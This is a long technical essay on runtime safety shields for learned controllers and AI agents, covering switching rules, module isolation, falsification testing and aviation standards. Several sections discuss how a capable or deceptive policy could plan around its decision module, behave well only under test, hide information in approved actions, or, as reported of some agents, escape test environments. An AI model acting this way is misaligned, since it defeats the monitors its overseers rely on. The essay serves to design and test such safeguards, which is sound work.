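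SOTER has a separate condition to ensure that the policy eventually gets control back. From every safe state, the fallback controller must bring the system within a finite time into a smaller set of states from which any controller would be safe for 2Δ. The safety proof does not need this condition, and a simple fallback may not meet it. For example, a fallback that can only brake will never return control to the policy if the vehicle stops less than 10 cm from the wall, because the vehicle lacks the room for two periods of full acceleration. The rover's fallback avoids this by driving away from obstacles.

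Guaranteeing that a policy regains control doesn't guarantee that it makes progress. If the policy makes another unsafe proposal as soon as it regains control, it will lose control again, as often as the rule permits.

### Limits on switching and their costs

The simplest remedy for rapid alternation is a minimum dwell time, which keeps a controller in charge for a set period after a switch. *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that too short a dwell time can cause instability, while too long a dwell time makes the system slow to respond. Jäger and colleagues want the fallback controller to stabilise the system before the policy takes over again.

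Suppose each turn of the policy multiplies the error by at most g, and the fallback controller reduces an error to at most c × e^(−λt) of its size after t seconds. The error then shrinks over each full cycle if the fallback controller keeps control for longer than

ln(cg) / λ.

With c = g = 2 and λ = 1 per second, that is about 1.4 s. But nobody has proved a value of g for an unverified policy, so engineers must either rely on the recoverable set to limit the error or measure g and hope the policy doesn't find a worse case.

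A simplex shield can impose a dwell time, or minimum time in control, on the fallback controller but not on the policy. If the policy had to stay in control for 1.5 s, the shield could not stop an unsafe action during that time. The policy can therefore always give up control early by proposing an unsafe action, and a long dwell time for the fallback controller makes each override more disruptive.

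Using separate thresholds for taking control from the policy and handing it back has a milder drawback. If the speeding vehicle's policy gets control back only at 18 m/s, the shield takes over about once a second instead of almost four times, but the average speed drops from 19.65 to about 19 m/s. The exact threshold seems to matter little in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues found their systems fairly insensitive to it, and changing the delivery robot's return threshold by up to 20% had no systematic effect. Neither result covers a policy that has learned to exploit a particular threshold.

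Designers can also limit how many times the policy gets control back. Requiring a person to re-enable the policy after every override, as in the original simplex design, stops the policy from using the fallback controller repeatedly or forcing the two controllers to alternate. But if 1 check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, a vehicle checked ten times a second would need about 29 manual resets in an eight-hour shift. Allowing several returns before a lockout reduces the number of resets, but it also lets the policy use several overrides to gain reward.

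### Switching rules optimized for performance

Miller and colleagues optimize the switching rule instead of setting such limits by hand. They show that switching at the edge of the recoverable set can be needlessly strict. In their example, the policy endlessly moves the system to a second state and back without causing harm. The fallback controller would cause harm if it took over in the second state, so that state isn't recoverable, and a simplex shield therefore never lets the policy act. A rule that always uses the policy is safe and earns far more reward.

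Their method trains a switching rule by reinforcement learning, with a reward for using the policy, for example, and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. For a system with n states, a maximum reward of r_max per step and a discount factor γ, the penalty is

r_max / (γⁿ × (1 − γ)).

This penalty is large enough to outweigh all the reward a rule could collect before and after a violation. Miller and colleagues prove that if the best rule under the modified reward has a value of at least zero, it is also the best safe rule. In the experiments, they replaced n with the length of an episode. For 400 steps, a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.995, the penalty is about 1,485.

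The learned rules often used the policy more than a reachability check did. In the first version of each scenario, policy use rose from 12% with the check to 54% with the learned rules in cruise control, and from 65% to 89% for an aircraft avoiding obstacles. It fell from 78% to 53% for a ground vehicle with an obstacle in its path. None of the learned rules caused a violation in 100 randomized tests per scenario.

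The theorem applies only if training finds the best rule, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. Miller and colleagues evaluated the rules after each round of training and chose among those that had been safe. In one scenario, they got no safe rule until they doubled the width of the neural network. Confidence in a learned rule's safety therefore depends on test results, unlike confidence in a verified simplex shield.

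It also depends on the policy it was trained with. In the example where the policy brings the system back from an unrecoverable state, safety relies on the policy always doing so. If developers retrain the policy and it stays in that state, perhaps because the reward is higher there, the fallback controller can no longer help. The recoverable-set rule remains safe with the retrained policy, although it makes no use of the original policy's ability to bring the system back.

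Optimizing the switching rule can also work against the task if the reward measures the wrong thing. In cruise control, a rule rewarded for using the policy used it 65% of the time, while one rewarded for staying close to the target position used it only 6% of the time. If the system is also required to finish a job, there may be no best switching rule. Suppose it earns reward by moving back and forth between two states and must visit a goal once. The visit reduces its total reward, but discounting makes the reduction smaller the later the visit comes. Every rule that eventually visits the goal therefore earns less than one that waits longer. A designer who wants the job done by a certain time has to include the deadline in the requirement.

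## Whether a capable or deceptive policy could target the decision module

A policy with no concept of a shield can still learn to stall until its shield relaxes, or to drive where the shield's sensors are poor, because training reinforces behaviour that earns reward. A more capable policy could arrive at the same behaviour by working out how the decision module decides and planning around it. The behaviour can look identical in both cases, but planning needs much less trial and error and is harder to catch in tests.

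### Selection and planning

Selection finds flaws through repetition, which is how the Road Runner agent found its blocker's blind spot. The agent's rising death rate showed that something had changed. Selection is much less likely to find a flaw that rarely turns up by chance. If random behaviour reaches a flaw in 1 episode in 10 million, 100,000 training episodes have about a 1% chance of reaching it even once.

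A policy that can plan doesn't have to come across a flaw by chance before exploiting it. For example, one shield wrongly approves some accelerations because it rounds distances to the nearest 5 m. A policy that could read the module's code might work out from the rounding rule where the error lies and exploit it on its first trip. Repairs would also hold a planning policy back less, because it can look for the next flaw as soon as it learns of a fix, whereas selection has to start searching again.

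Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a policy is planning. The two-faced policy in Simulation-Oversight seemed to plan, but it was a small table of numbers that could not plan. However, training that rewards planning in general might produce a policy that can plan around a module it wasn't trained with.

### What deliberate targeting requires

To plan around the decision module, a policy needs:

- information about how the module decides;
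- a flaw that it can reach;
- a channel through which it can act on the flaw;
- a goal that this would serve;
- restraint while developers are testing it, if the tests would otherwise expose it.

The table compares three kinds of policy. The motor controller is a small network that turns a motor's position and speed into a torque. The robot policy is a large network that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. The agent is a language model that can run programs, edit files and send messages.

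| Condition | Small motor controller | Large robot policy | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Only what training has built into its responses | Sees when the robot does not move as commanded; may have general knowledge of safety filters | May be able to read the module's code, manuals or logs |
| Reachable flaw | Wrong model, rounding, delay | The same, plus mistakes in recognising objects | Any command whose effects the module misjudges |
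| Channel | The torque command | The robot's body, and often a shared computer | Files, networks and the people who read its messages |
| Goal | None that it represents | Perhaps finishing its task | Finishing a task that the module blocks, or some other aim |
| Restraint in tests | Very unlikely, since it has no concept of a test | Possible, if it can tell a laboratory from a home | Possible, if it recognises a test |

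The motor controller can't plan, so only selection can lead it to a flaw. The robot policy is the hardest to judge. An arm that can lift a cup can also cover a camera, but whether the policy would ever do so to affect its shield probably depends on how much general knowledge it picked up in training. It may also act differently in a laboratory and a home without intending to, because the images differ.

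The language-model agent could meet every condition. Its task may be enough to give it the goal, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. For example, an agent told to deliver a working program has a reason to get around a module that blocks a step in the installation.

The flaw can also be a wrong parameter setting. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety filters on humanoid robots keep their guarantees only when engineers have set the parameters correctly, and that an attacker can exploit wrong settings to cause collisions. The attacker in the paper is a person, not the robot's own policy.

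Designers can try to remove any of these conditions, but some are easier to check than others. Keeping the module's design secret works only until someone leaks it or the policy infers it. The policy's goals and its restraint are hard to observe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that it is difficult to extract what a black-box model "believes". Flaws and channels belong to the module and its surroundings, so engineers can look for them without running the policy. If they remove every reachable flaw, or every channel to one, the policy can't succeed, whatever its goals.

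### Why intent makes no difference to a correct module

The shield's guarantee holds even for a policy whose goal is to hit the wall, because the module applies the same test, d ≥ v²/10 after the next step, whatever the policy's goal. Such a policy could learn only the exact limit by reading the module's code.

Deception doesn't help a policy either, because the module's decisions don't depend on the policy's past behavior. If a policy drives perfectly for 1,000 trips and then proposes full acceleration 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the module rejects the proposal just as it would have on the first trip.

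This argument is the best reason to rely on a shield when nobody understands the policy it constrains, but it applies only to modules that judge each action independently of earlier ones. If a rule returns control to the policy after a series of safe proposals, a policy that plans ahead could exploit the rule to choose when it regains control.

### Why intent matters to the evidence

The theorem implies that a policy's intent makes no difference to the module, provided the theorem's premises hold. Engineers can prove some of these premises but have to support others with tests. Statistical analysis of those tests usually assumes that the policy will behave the same way later.

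Suppose an engineer thinks a policy has a 98% chance of being harmless, a 1% chance of being one that tries to interfere with the decision module in 1 run in 100, and a 1% chance of being one that tries only when nobody is testing it. The engineer then observes 1,000 test runs without an attempt. A policy that tries in 1 run in 100 would produce this record with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the tests practically rule it out. A policy that tries only when nobody is testing it would produce the same record every time, so its probability is still about 1%, and another million clean test runs wouldn't lower it.

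Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any empirical evaluation of an AI system assumes that the test inputs are similar enough to those the system will meet in use. This makes it hard to rule out deceptive alignment by testing, because a deceptive system could recognise features peculiar to the test environment and act to subvert the evaluation. They also cite a result showing that someone could plant a backdoor in a model and make the backdoor cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Testing also misses less exotic failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

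How much deception during testing weakens a shield depends on what the tests are meant to establish. The strength of a vehicle's brakes doesn't depend on the policy, and engineers can measure it at any speed they choose with a test driver or a scripted controller. A deceptive policy can't distort those results because it isn't running. But if engineers infer that the policy can't reach the decision module's memory because it never did so in testing, the inference is justified only if the policy tried.

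The problem is also serious for shields that learn their model while the policy trains. If the policy avoids certain situations during training, the shield gets no data about them. Engineers would have to collect that data another way, such as by using a second controller that deliberately enters those situations.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending shield-like guarantees to a much wider range of AI systems. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. In a simplex shield, f is the world model, the set of unsafe states gives the specification, and the proof and runtime check together serve as the verifier. The proposal does not require the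 AI to be interpretable or to be produced in a particular way.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An AI could submit each action with a proof that it is safe, and a simple program could check the proof before the action is taken. For example, a policy 44 m from the wall at 20 m/s might propose to hold its speed for 0.2 s and then brake. The proof would show that the 4 m travelled before braking plus the 40 m needed to stop is no more than 44 m. At 43 m, no policy, however intelligent, could write a valid proof for the same plan, because the claim would be false. The check therefore works whether or not the AI shares human aims. Tegmark and Omohundro add that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very probably find the weaknesses and exploit them.

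The plan would apply the same principle to hardware, with chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the chip's requirements. Writing such proofs by hand takes enormous effort, so the plan relies on AI to do most of the work.

Andrew Dickson objects that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to physical machines. A proof might show that a certain design of DNA synthesiser can't make a dangerous virus, but not that the machine in a laboratory matches the design, so someone would have to keep inspecting the machine. Dickson also argues that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a whole human body, using data about its initial state that nobody can collect.

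Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) replies that a model needn't be exact as long as it overapproximates the real system, as a sound shield's model does. Ammann suggests testing whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and forbidding the virus if so. This would also forbid some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

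That is a good answer to the demand for precision. It doesn't solve the problem of effects that the model omits, such as a delay in the brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the model explicitly. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

At ε = 0.1%, this gives 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The limit ε also has to hold for the steps this policy chooses, not just for ordinary driving.

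Zac Hatfield-Dodds is more sceptical. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to develop verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. A comment on Ammann's essay adds that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI to argue that they are important. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This last objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a runtime monitor can detect some cases where it isn't.

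The objection about scope is stronger, and Ammann concedes much of it. The essay says the approach doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It suits tasks such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. But it is also meant for AI systems that might exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of that.

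Omohundro's answer in the same discussion is a gatekeeper between the AI and the equipment. For DNA synthesis, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. The gatekeeper can then work without a theory of viruses or human psychology, although the board still has to judge each sequence. But the gatekeeper blocks every useful sequence that the board hasn't considered.

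Much of this disagreement disappears for a vehicle's decision module, because the domain is narrow and the harm is easy to define, but all of it remains for a language-model agent. Nobody has an accurate f for the effects of an arbitrary program or message, so the agent's module has to use either a restrictive list or a judgement without proof. The policies most able to plan around a module therefore tend to work in domains where a correct module is hardest to build.

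### Isolating the decision module

A proof about the decision module doesn't help if the policy can alter the module's memory, delay its calculations, falsify its readings or send commands to the motors directly. Early simplex systems ran the policy, the fallback controller and the module as programs on the same computer. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) point out in *S3A* that the safety of these systems therefore also depended on the operating system.

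S3A moves the decision module and the fallback controller to a separate, trusted chip and assumes that malware may control the policy. It was a response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial motors. In one case, Stuxnet ran a motor at up to 1,604 Hz, above its normal range of 807 to 1,210 Hz, and hid the change from the operators. Under S3A, an attacker with full administrator rights on the main computer can't get a dangerous command past the chip. The chip also measures how long the policy's program takes to run and can switch to the fallback controller if the time is unusual. On the test system, it detected deviations as small as 0.6 microseconds.

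Timing checks of this kind suit simple control programs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) notes that neural networks on graphics processors have highly variable delays, so an unusual running time would mean little for a large policy. S3A also assumes that engineers rarely update the system and never do so remotely. That assumption would not hold for many robots and most language-model agents.

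A separate chip adds weight and cost, so other designs isolate the module on a shared computer. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, did this on a small drone. They assumed that an attacker could hide malicious code in an update to the policy and use it to starve the fallback controller of resources. They ran the policy in a container, which limits what a program can see and use, and restricted its share of processor time, memory traffic and network messages. The trusted side read the sensors and passed the readings to the policy, which had no direct access to them.

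In a test flight without the memory restriction, a program in the container made so many memory requests that the drone crashed. With the restriction, the drone wobbled and recovered. In another flight, a flood of messages made the drone fly in widening circles until the monitor detected the error and switched to the fallback controller. Chen and colleagues considered only attacks that overload the system, and assumed the attacker could not escape the container. Their prototype also used ordinary Linux on the trusted side, because no available autopilot hardware worked with a verified operating system.

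Nesti and colleagues use a stronger barrier, a hypervisor, which is a thin layer of software that divides one chip into two virtual computers. The policy runs on one, under Linux. The other runs the decision module and the fallback controller, and handles the sensors and motors. The hypervisor reserves memory capacity for each side so that heavy computation by the policy can't delay the module. If the policy's answer is late, the fallback controller takes over. The hypervisor can also shut down the policy's side and restore a trusted copy if it detects abnormal behaviour. The safety argument now depends on the hypervisor too, but the hypervisor has much less code than a full operating system, which gives an attacker fewer openings.

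Isolating the decision module in a computer's memory does not fully protect it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. A policy could also cover the module's camera or persuade someone to switch the module off, and memory isolation would not prevent either.

Approved actions can also carry information. If the vehicle's policy may choose any acceleration from −5 to 3 m/s² in steps of 0.01, it has 801 options at each check. That is 9.6 bits per check, or 96 bits a second, enough for about 12 letters. This matters only if a person or another machine reads the message. Ammann suggests accepting an AI's answer only with a proof that no other answer is correct, so the AI can choose only whether to give the answer. A driving policy needs more freedom. Even rounding its accelerations to whole numbers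 would leave about 32 bits a second.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had gone beyond their test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents are good evidence that agents can find and use channels their developers left open unintentionally. It is unclear whether any of the environments had a verified shield, and without one the incidents are not evidence that a correct, isolated module fails against a capable agent. If there was a verified shield, investigators would need to find out which of its premises was false. Leaving a test environment also does not show by itself that an agent set out to deceive anyone.

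### Verified and learned modules

Even a perfectly isolated module has to read the policy's proposals, and these can mislead some modules much more easily than others. The vehicle's module takes distance and speed from its own sensors, and a single number from the policy. With 801 possible accelerations, engineers can check every proposal in a given state. They can't do this for a module that reads an agent's commands. If a command has 50 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible commands. Engineers therefore need either a proof that covers all of them or confidence that the module generalises correctly from a small sample.

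The two kinds of module also make different errors. Nesti and colleagues describe mathematical methods for calculating the region from which a fallback controller can bring a system back to balance. If the model is right, the calculated region lies inside the true one. A neural network can estimate the region when those methods are impractical, but its estimate may include some states from which the controller can't recover. Nesti and colleagues advise engineers to certify such a network before using it in the module.

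Designers are most tempted to use a learned module when the rule is hard to formalize, as with "do nothing harmful". Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight kinds of safety specification by how much safety each would provide, and a rule written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI comes third from the bottom. They warn that a measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgments well in normal situations but no longer do so once a system optimizes against it. A specification may therefore need to be more accurate when the policy plans well.

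Designers can combine a verified module with a learned one by executing an action only if both accept it. The learned module can add restrictions but can't approve anything that the verified one rejects. For a language-model agent, the verified module might limit which files and network addresses a command can reach, while the learned one evaluates what the command would do there. An agent that fooled the learned module could misuse the files and addresses it was allowed to reach, but it couldn't reach any others.

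## How to test a shield against a policy that optimizes

The proof behind a shield covers every policy, but engineers can support some of the proof's premises only with tests. An ordinary test runs one policy through a sample of conditions. Optimization can then move the policy into conditions the sample missed, so a shield also needs tests that search for its failures.

### What a clean test record shows

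Suppose a vehicle completes 3,000 independent trips without a crash. If its crash rate per trip is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. Engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the crash rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n clean trips give an upper bound of about 3/n. A single crash in the 3,000 trips would raise the bound to 0.16%. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion clean trips.

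The bound applies only to the tested policy in the tested conditions. For example, if the brakes are weaker than the shield assumes, the cautious policy from the 240 m trip can still complete all 3,000 trips safely, but it could crash on every one after being retrained for speed.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a shield works if the policy rarely proposes unsafe actions. If the policy proposed only six unsafe actions in 3,000 trips and the shield caught them all, the 95% upper bound on the shield's failure rate per unsafe proposal is 39%.

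Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) show in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that random trials can miss a policy's failures. They trained more than 250 policies on each of two simulated navigation tasks and examined the five best. On the simpler task, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a mathematical check of the networks found inputs that would make each of them collide. Trials without a failure are even less informative when the policy was chosen as the best of many. If 250 policies each failed in 3% of trials, about 12 would still complete 100 trials without a failure.

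### Why training for reward can leave violations

Training may not remove rare violations, because they hardly affect average reward. Suppose a violation carries a 100-point penalty and happens in 1 episode in 10,000. The penalty then lowers the average return by 0.01 points. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over a million episodes still has a standard error of 0.01 points, so the loss is barely detectable. If the behaviour that causes the violation also adds 0.02 points per episode, the policy with the highest average reward will include that behaviour.

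*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) was an early study that showed how far reward and safety can diverge. The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not losing a life or not letting a gun overheat, and tested seven agents trained with five well-known algorithms. The games and agents were deterministic apart from a random delay at the start, so the researchers could run every agent from all 30 starting states and get exact results across those delays.

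Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property passed. Twenty-four properties failed for every agent, and only four held for all of them. An agent has to satisfy three of those four to score even a tenth of what a human scores, so the agents probably satisfied them as a side effect of earning points. In the game Assault, every agent let its gun overheat, which it could have prevented by pausing its fire.

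Agents with higher rewards tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but none satisfied half of the properties. Giacobbe and colleagues conjecture that violations remain because training optimizes expected reward, while safety depends on the worst case. They describe the remaining violations as relatively rare. That is hard to reconcile with their results, because in most cases an agent either satisfied a property from all 30 starting states or violated it from all 30. The study is therefore better evidence that a reward can fail to capture safety than that the resulting violations are rare.

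They then added a shield that simulated the game a few steps ahead. It fixed the simple properties, but the agents' rewards rose only slightly, which helps explain why training had not fixed them already. Looking five steps ahead wasn't enough for the harder properties. For one agent, 26 of the 43 still failed from every starting state.

### Searching for the worst case

In worst-case testing, engineers search for failures instead of sampling at random, a method they call falsification. They first freeze the shield, including its code, thresholds and timing. If they change it during the search, the results they already have apply to an older version of the shield.

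They then need a simulator that is more detailed than the shield's own model. A simulator built on the same model can reveal programming errors but not abstraction gaps, because it leaves out the same things as the shield. The delivery robot discussed earlier had such a gap, since its lookahead was long enough in the shield's model but not on the physical robot. For the vehicle, the more detailed simulator should include worn brakes, brake delay, wet patches, sensor errors and late checks.

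The search also needs a score that improves as the system gets closer to failure. If the score counted only crashes, nearly all early attempts would score zero and give the search no direction. For the vehicle, the score could be the distance left to the wall when it stops, or the impact speed if it hits the wall. A learning algorithm or optimizer then varies the policy and the disturbances to reduce the distance and, once the vehicle crashes, to raise the impact speed.

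Engineers should run this search with at least two objectives. They should reward some policies for crashing, to test whether the shield can fail at all. They should train others on the real task reward, using many starting points and algorithms, to test which failures ordinary training is likely to find. The disturbances need limits in both cases, since a strong enough gust would defeat any shield.

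So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, limit the total effort of the disturbances. With the fallback controller in charge, they define the robustness of a state x as

J(x) = the smallest possible value of ∫ ℓ(d_t) dt that leads to failure,

where d_t is the disturbance at time t and ℓ measures its effort. If J(x) is at least D, the fallback controller can keep the system safe from x against any disturbance whose total effort stays below D.

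For the vehicle, let the effort be the total speed that a disturbance adds. The cheapest attack is one sudden push at the start of braking, which gives

J = √(10d) − v.

The vehicle has 10 m to spare when it is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and also when it is 12.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s. A push of 2.4 m/s is enough to cause a crash in the first case, but the second takes a push of 6.2 m/s. Distance to the edge of the recoverable set therefore does not fully measure how much error the system can tolerate.

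For more complex systems, So and colleagues estimate J with reinforcement learning. They alternate between training an adversary to cause failure with as little effort as possible and training the fallback controller to resist it. Finally, they fix the fallback controller and train the adversary once more. They tested the filters in simulations that included navigation through an adversarial crowd, and on a four-legged robot avoiding a small drone. They report that their filters achieved better trade-offs between safety and task performance than the other filters they tested.

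Their comparison also shows that a test can miss failures depending on how it limits disturbances. Some filters assume a maximum disturbance at each moment. In the runs shown, brief disturbances exceeded that maximum and caused collisions, although their total effort stayed within the budget that So and colleagues' filter allowed for. A search limited to the assumed maximum would have missed those collisions.

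This kind of search doesn't need a policy and can start from any state where the shield might hand over to the fallback controller, including states no policy has visited. It tests the fallback controller and the recoverable set, but finding errors in switching, timing or the handling of proposals requires a search over policies as well.

### Tracing a failure to a premise

A crash in the search shows that something is wrong, but not what. In the earlier examples, a vehicle with worn brakes and one with a 0.2 s brake delay both hit the wall at 6.4 m/s. Engineers can find the cause by replaying the recorded proposals and removing one suspected fault at a time:

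- If the crash disappears when they replace the simulator with the shield's own model, the cause is an abstraction gap.
- If it disappears when the decision module receives the true state, the cause is a sensor error.
- If it disappears when every decision is on time, the cause is a delay.
- If it disappears when the policy can affect the system only through its proposed actions, the policy was using another channel.
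- If it persists after all of these changes, the recoverable set or the code is probably wrong.

If the harm occurs without the system ever entering a state that the rule forbids, the rule itself is incomplete.

Some failures need two faults at once, so fixing either one prevents them. After a repair, the engineers must freeze the new shield and search for failures again, because a repair can expose another weakness, as happened with earlier versions of the Road Runner blocker.

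### What a failed search proves

A search that finds no failure proves only that this searcher found none in that simulator within its computing budget. It can still be good evidence if the searcher is strong. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the shield has a reachable flaw. If the searcher would find such a flaw 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to 1.1%. If it would find the flaw half the time, the chance falls to 5.3%, and if it would find the flaw only 1% of the time, the chance barely changes.

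Engineers can estimate how well a searcher finds faults by planting known ones. If the searcher finds all 20 planted faults, they can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of faults of that kind. The estimate doesn't apply to kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

A numerical example shows the same limitation in the method of So and colleagues. Any attack the adversary finds gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to cause failure, because a better adversary might need less. Suppose the best attack it finds from 50 m at 20 m/s needs a push of 4 m/s, but a push of 2.4 m/s is enough to cause a crash. A filter with a budget of 3 m/s would then wrongly treat the state as safe. So and colleagues therefore give guarantees only for the exact value of J, not for the learned estimate.

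The searcher should therefore be at least as capable as the policy the shield will face, with as much training and as much information about the shield. If a small network finds no failures, that is weak evidence that the shield will withstand a policy that can read the shield's code. Using a separate searcher still has an advantage over testing the policy itself. The searcher is trained to cause failures, so the result doesn't depend on whether the deployed policy holds back in tests.

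### Verifying a frozen policy with its shield

After training, engineers can try to prove that the policy is safe instead of searching for failures. A neural-network verifier takes a set of inputs and a description of bad outputs, and determines whether any of the inputs produces a bad output. Unlike a search, a completed proof doesn't depend on how clever an adversary is. But the problem is NP-complete, so verification can become impractical for large networks, and Corsi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to verify large language models.

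Combining verification with shielding can reduce the shield's runtime overhead. A sampling program first divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that look unsafe. A verifier then checks each region that looks safe and reclassifies any that contain a counterexample. During operation, the shield runs only in the regions that may be unsafe, because the verifier has proved the policy safe in the rest.

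On the simpler navigation task, sampling took four to eight minutes per policy and verification about two hours, on a cluster with 160 processors. With the ordinary shield always on, an episode took 31 to 40 times as long as without it. With the combined method, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and an episode took 13 to 22 times as long. On a second task, with a robot in an unknown arena, an episode took 4.4 to 4.8 times as long with the shield always on and 1.5 to 3.6 times as long with the combined method. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification on that task to save time, so those results rely on the sampling program's probabilistic guarantee.

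An ordinary shield remains sound after retraining, but the combined method switches the shield off wherever the old policy was safe, so a retrained policy may act dangerously there with nothing to stop it. Engineers therefore need to repeat the verification before every release or run the shield everywhere until they have. If the policy keeps learning in operation, the method offers no valid guarantee between verifications.

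For smaller systems, engineers can verify the policy and shield together. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the standard calculation. Fixing the policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain, in which every state has fixed probabilities for what happens next. A program called a model checker can then calculate the probability of harm within a given number of steps.

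Running a model checker on the policy and shield together can reveal strategies that a probabilistic shield misses. For the policy that tossed seven coins to get past the optimistic shield, the checker would add up all 128 paths and find a risk of 100%. The result is only as accurate as the checker's model, and retraining the policy invalidates it.

### What to record in operation

During operation, engineers should log both proposed and executed actions, along with the measurements in the table. These logs can reveal problems that tests missed, often before the problems cause harm.

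| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Rises after retraining | The policy depends on the shield or provokes overrides |
| Intervention rate | Falls while near misses increase | The policy has found a blind spot |
| Distance to the boundary | More time spent close to zero | Boundary riding, with less room for model errors |
| Prediction error | Large errors in certain places, or errors that grow over time | Abstraction gap, such as wet patches or worn brakes |
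| Decision time | Longest times approach the deadline | Late switching |

The measurements are more useful together. The distance to the boundary, for example, distinguishes a cautious policy from one that avoids interventions by braking at the last moment. The shield calculates that distance from its own model, so it can look safe when the model is wrong. Near misses therefore need to be measured independently, such as with a separate sensor or reports from people nearby.

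Averages can hide the errors that matter most, so engineers should look at the largest errors and where they occur. If a distance sensor is accurate except on one bend, the average prediction error stays small even if the policy has learned to use that bend on every trip. Frequent measurements also give earlier warnings than crashes do. If 1 check in 10,000 is late and the shield checks ten times a second, the log will contain about four late checks an hour.

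*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using test results in the runtime monitor, which would check both verified properties and how close the system is to known failure regions. This doesn't help with failure regions that testing never found. If developers penalize the policy for approaching known regions, training may move it towards unknown ones. The same problem arises with any measurement added to the reward, so developers should keep some measurements out of training.

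### What aviation standards require of the policy

Aviation has a published standard for shields, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which was written with drones in mind. It calls the policy the "complex function" and the fallback controller the "recovery function", and it divides the decision module into a safety monitor and a switch.

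Nearly all its mandatory requirements concern the shield. Designers must develop its components to the required level of assurance, account for delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and detect component failures. They must also determine the shield's coverage, the set of states where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and use the system only in those states.

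ASTM offers only recommendations for the policy. Designers should test it well enough that it performs as intended, prevent frequent switching, and keep false alarms at an acceptable rate. They should not use a shield to make up for a poorly designed policy. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the shield needs the level of assurance normally required for the policy's job. If a failure in that job could be catastrophic, the shield must meet the strictest level, even though the policy doesn't.

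ASTM's mandatory requirements neither mention nor exclude a policy that optimizes against its monitor. They require the shield to keep the aircraft within its limits and set no condition on the policy's behaviour. A designer who proves that the shield does this for every possible policy output has therefore covered an optimizing policy too. But ASTM leaves the choice of verification method to "acceptable engineering practices", so a designer might rely on simulations of ordinary faults instead. The standard also calculates coverage starting from the states in which the system is expected to operate, and optimization can change which states those are.

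One revision addressed a way the policy might interfere with the monitor. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the policy's output went directly to the monitor. In the published standard, it first goes through an input manager, which checks that the data have a valid format and range and agree with other measurements. This would stop a malformed command, but not a valid one that exploits an error in the monitor's model.

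The rules on upgrades matter more for optimizing policies. The 2021 edition aims to let developers upgrade the policy after certification with few changes to the approval. That is reasonable where the safety case rests on a proof about every policy, but less so where it rests on false-alarm rates, switching frequency or any premise that engineers tested only with the old policy. The US Federal Aviation Administration is stricter about learned systems in general. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site about drones, the agency's roadmap says that having to provide safety assurance for each update limits how often developers can release one.

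The FAA (2024) also lists "Do NOT Personify AI" among its guiding principles and treats AI as an engineering tool. Certification can still cover gaming under this principle, because gaming doesn't require intent. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor that has to make decisions under uncertainty may become so complex that certifying it is at least as hard as certifying the policy.

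EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, added reinforcement learning to its guidance paper on AI only in the proposed third issue. The evidence it expects for AI systems includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control. Robustness testing could include a worst-case search, but it could also mean checking that small sensor errors don't disturb the policy, which would reveal little about gaming.

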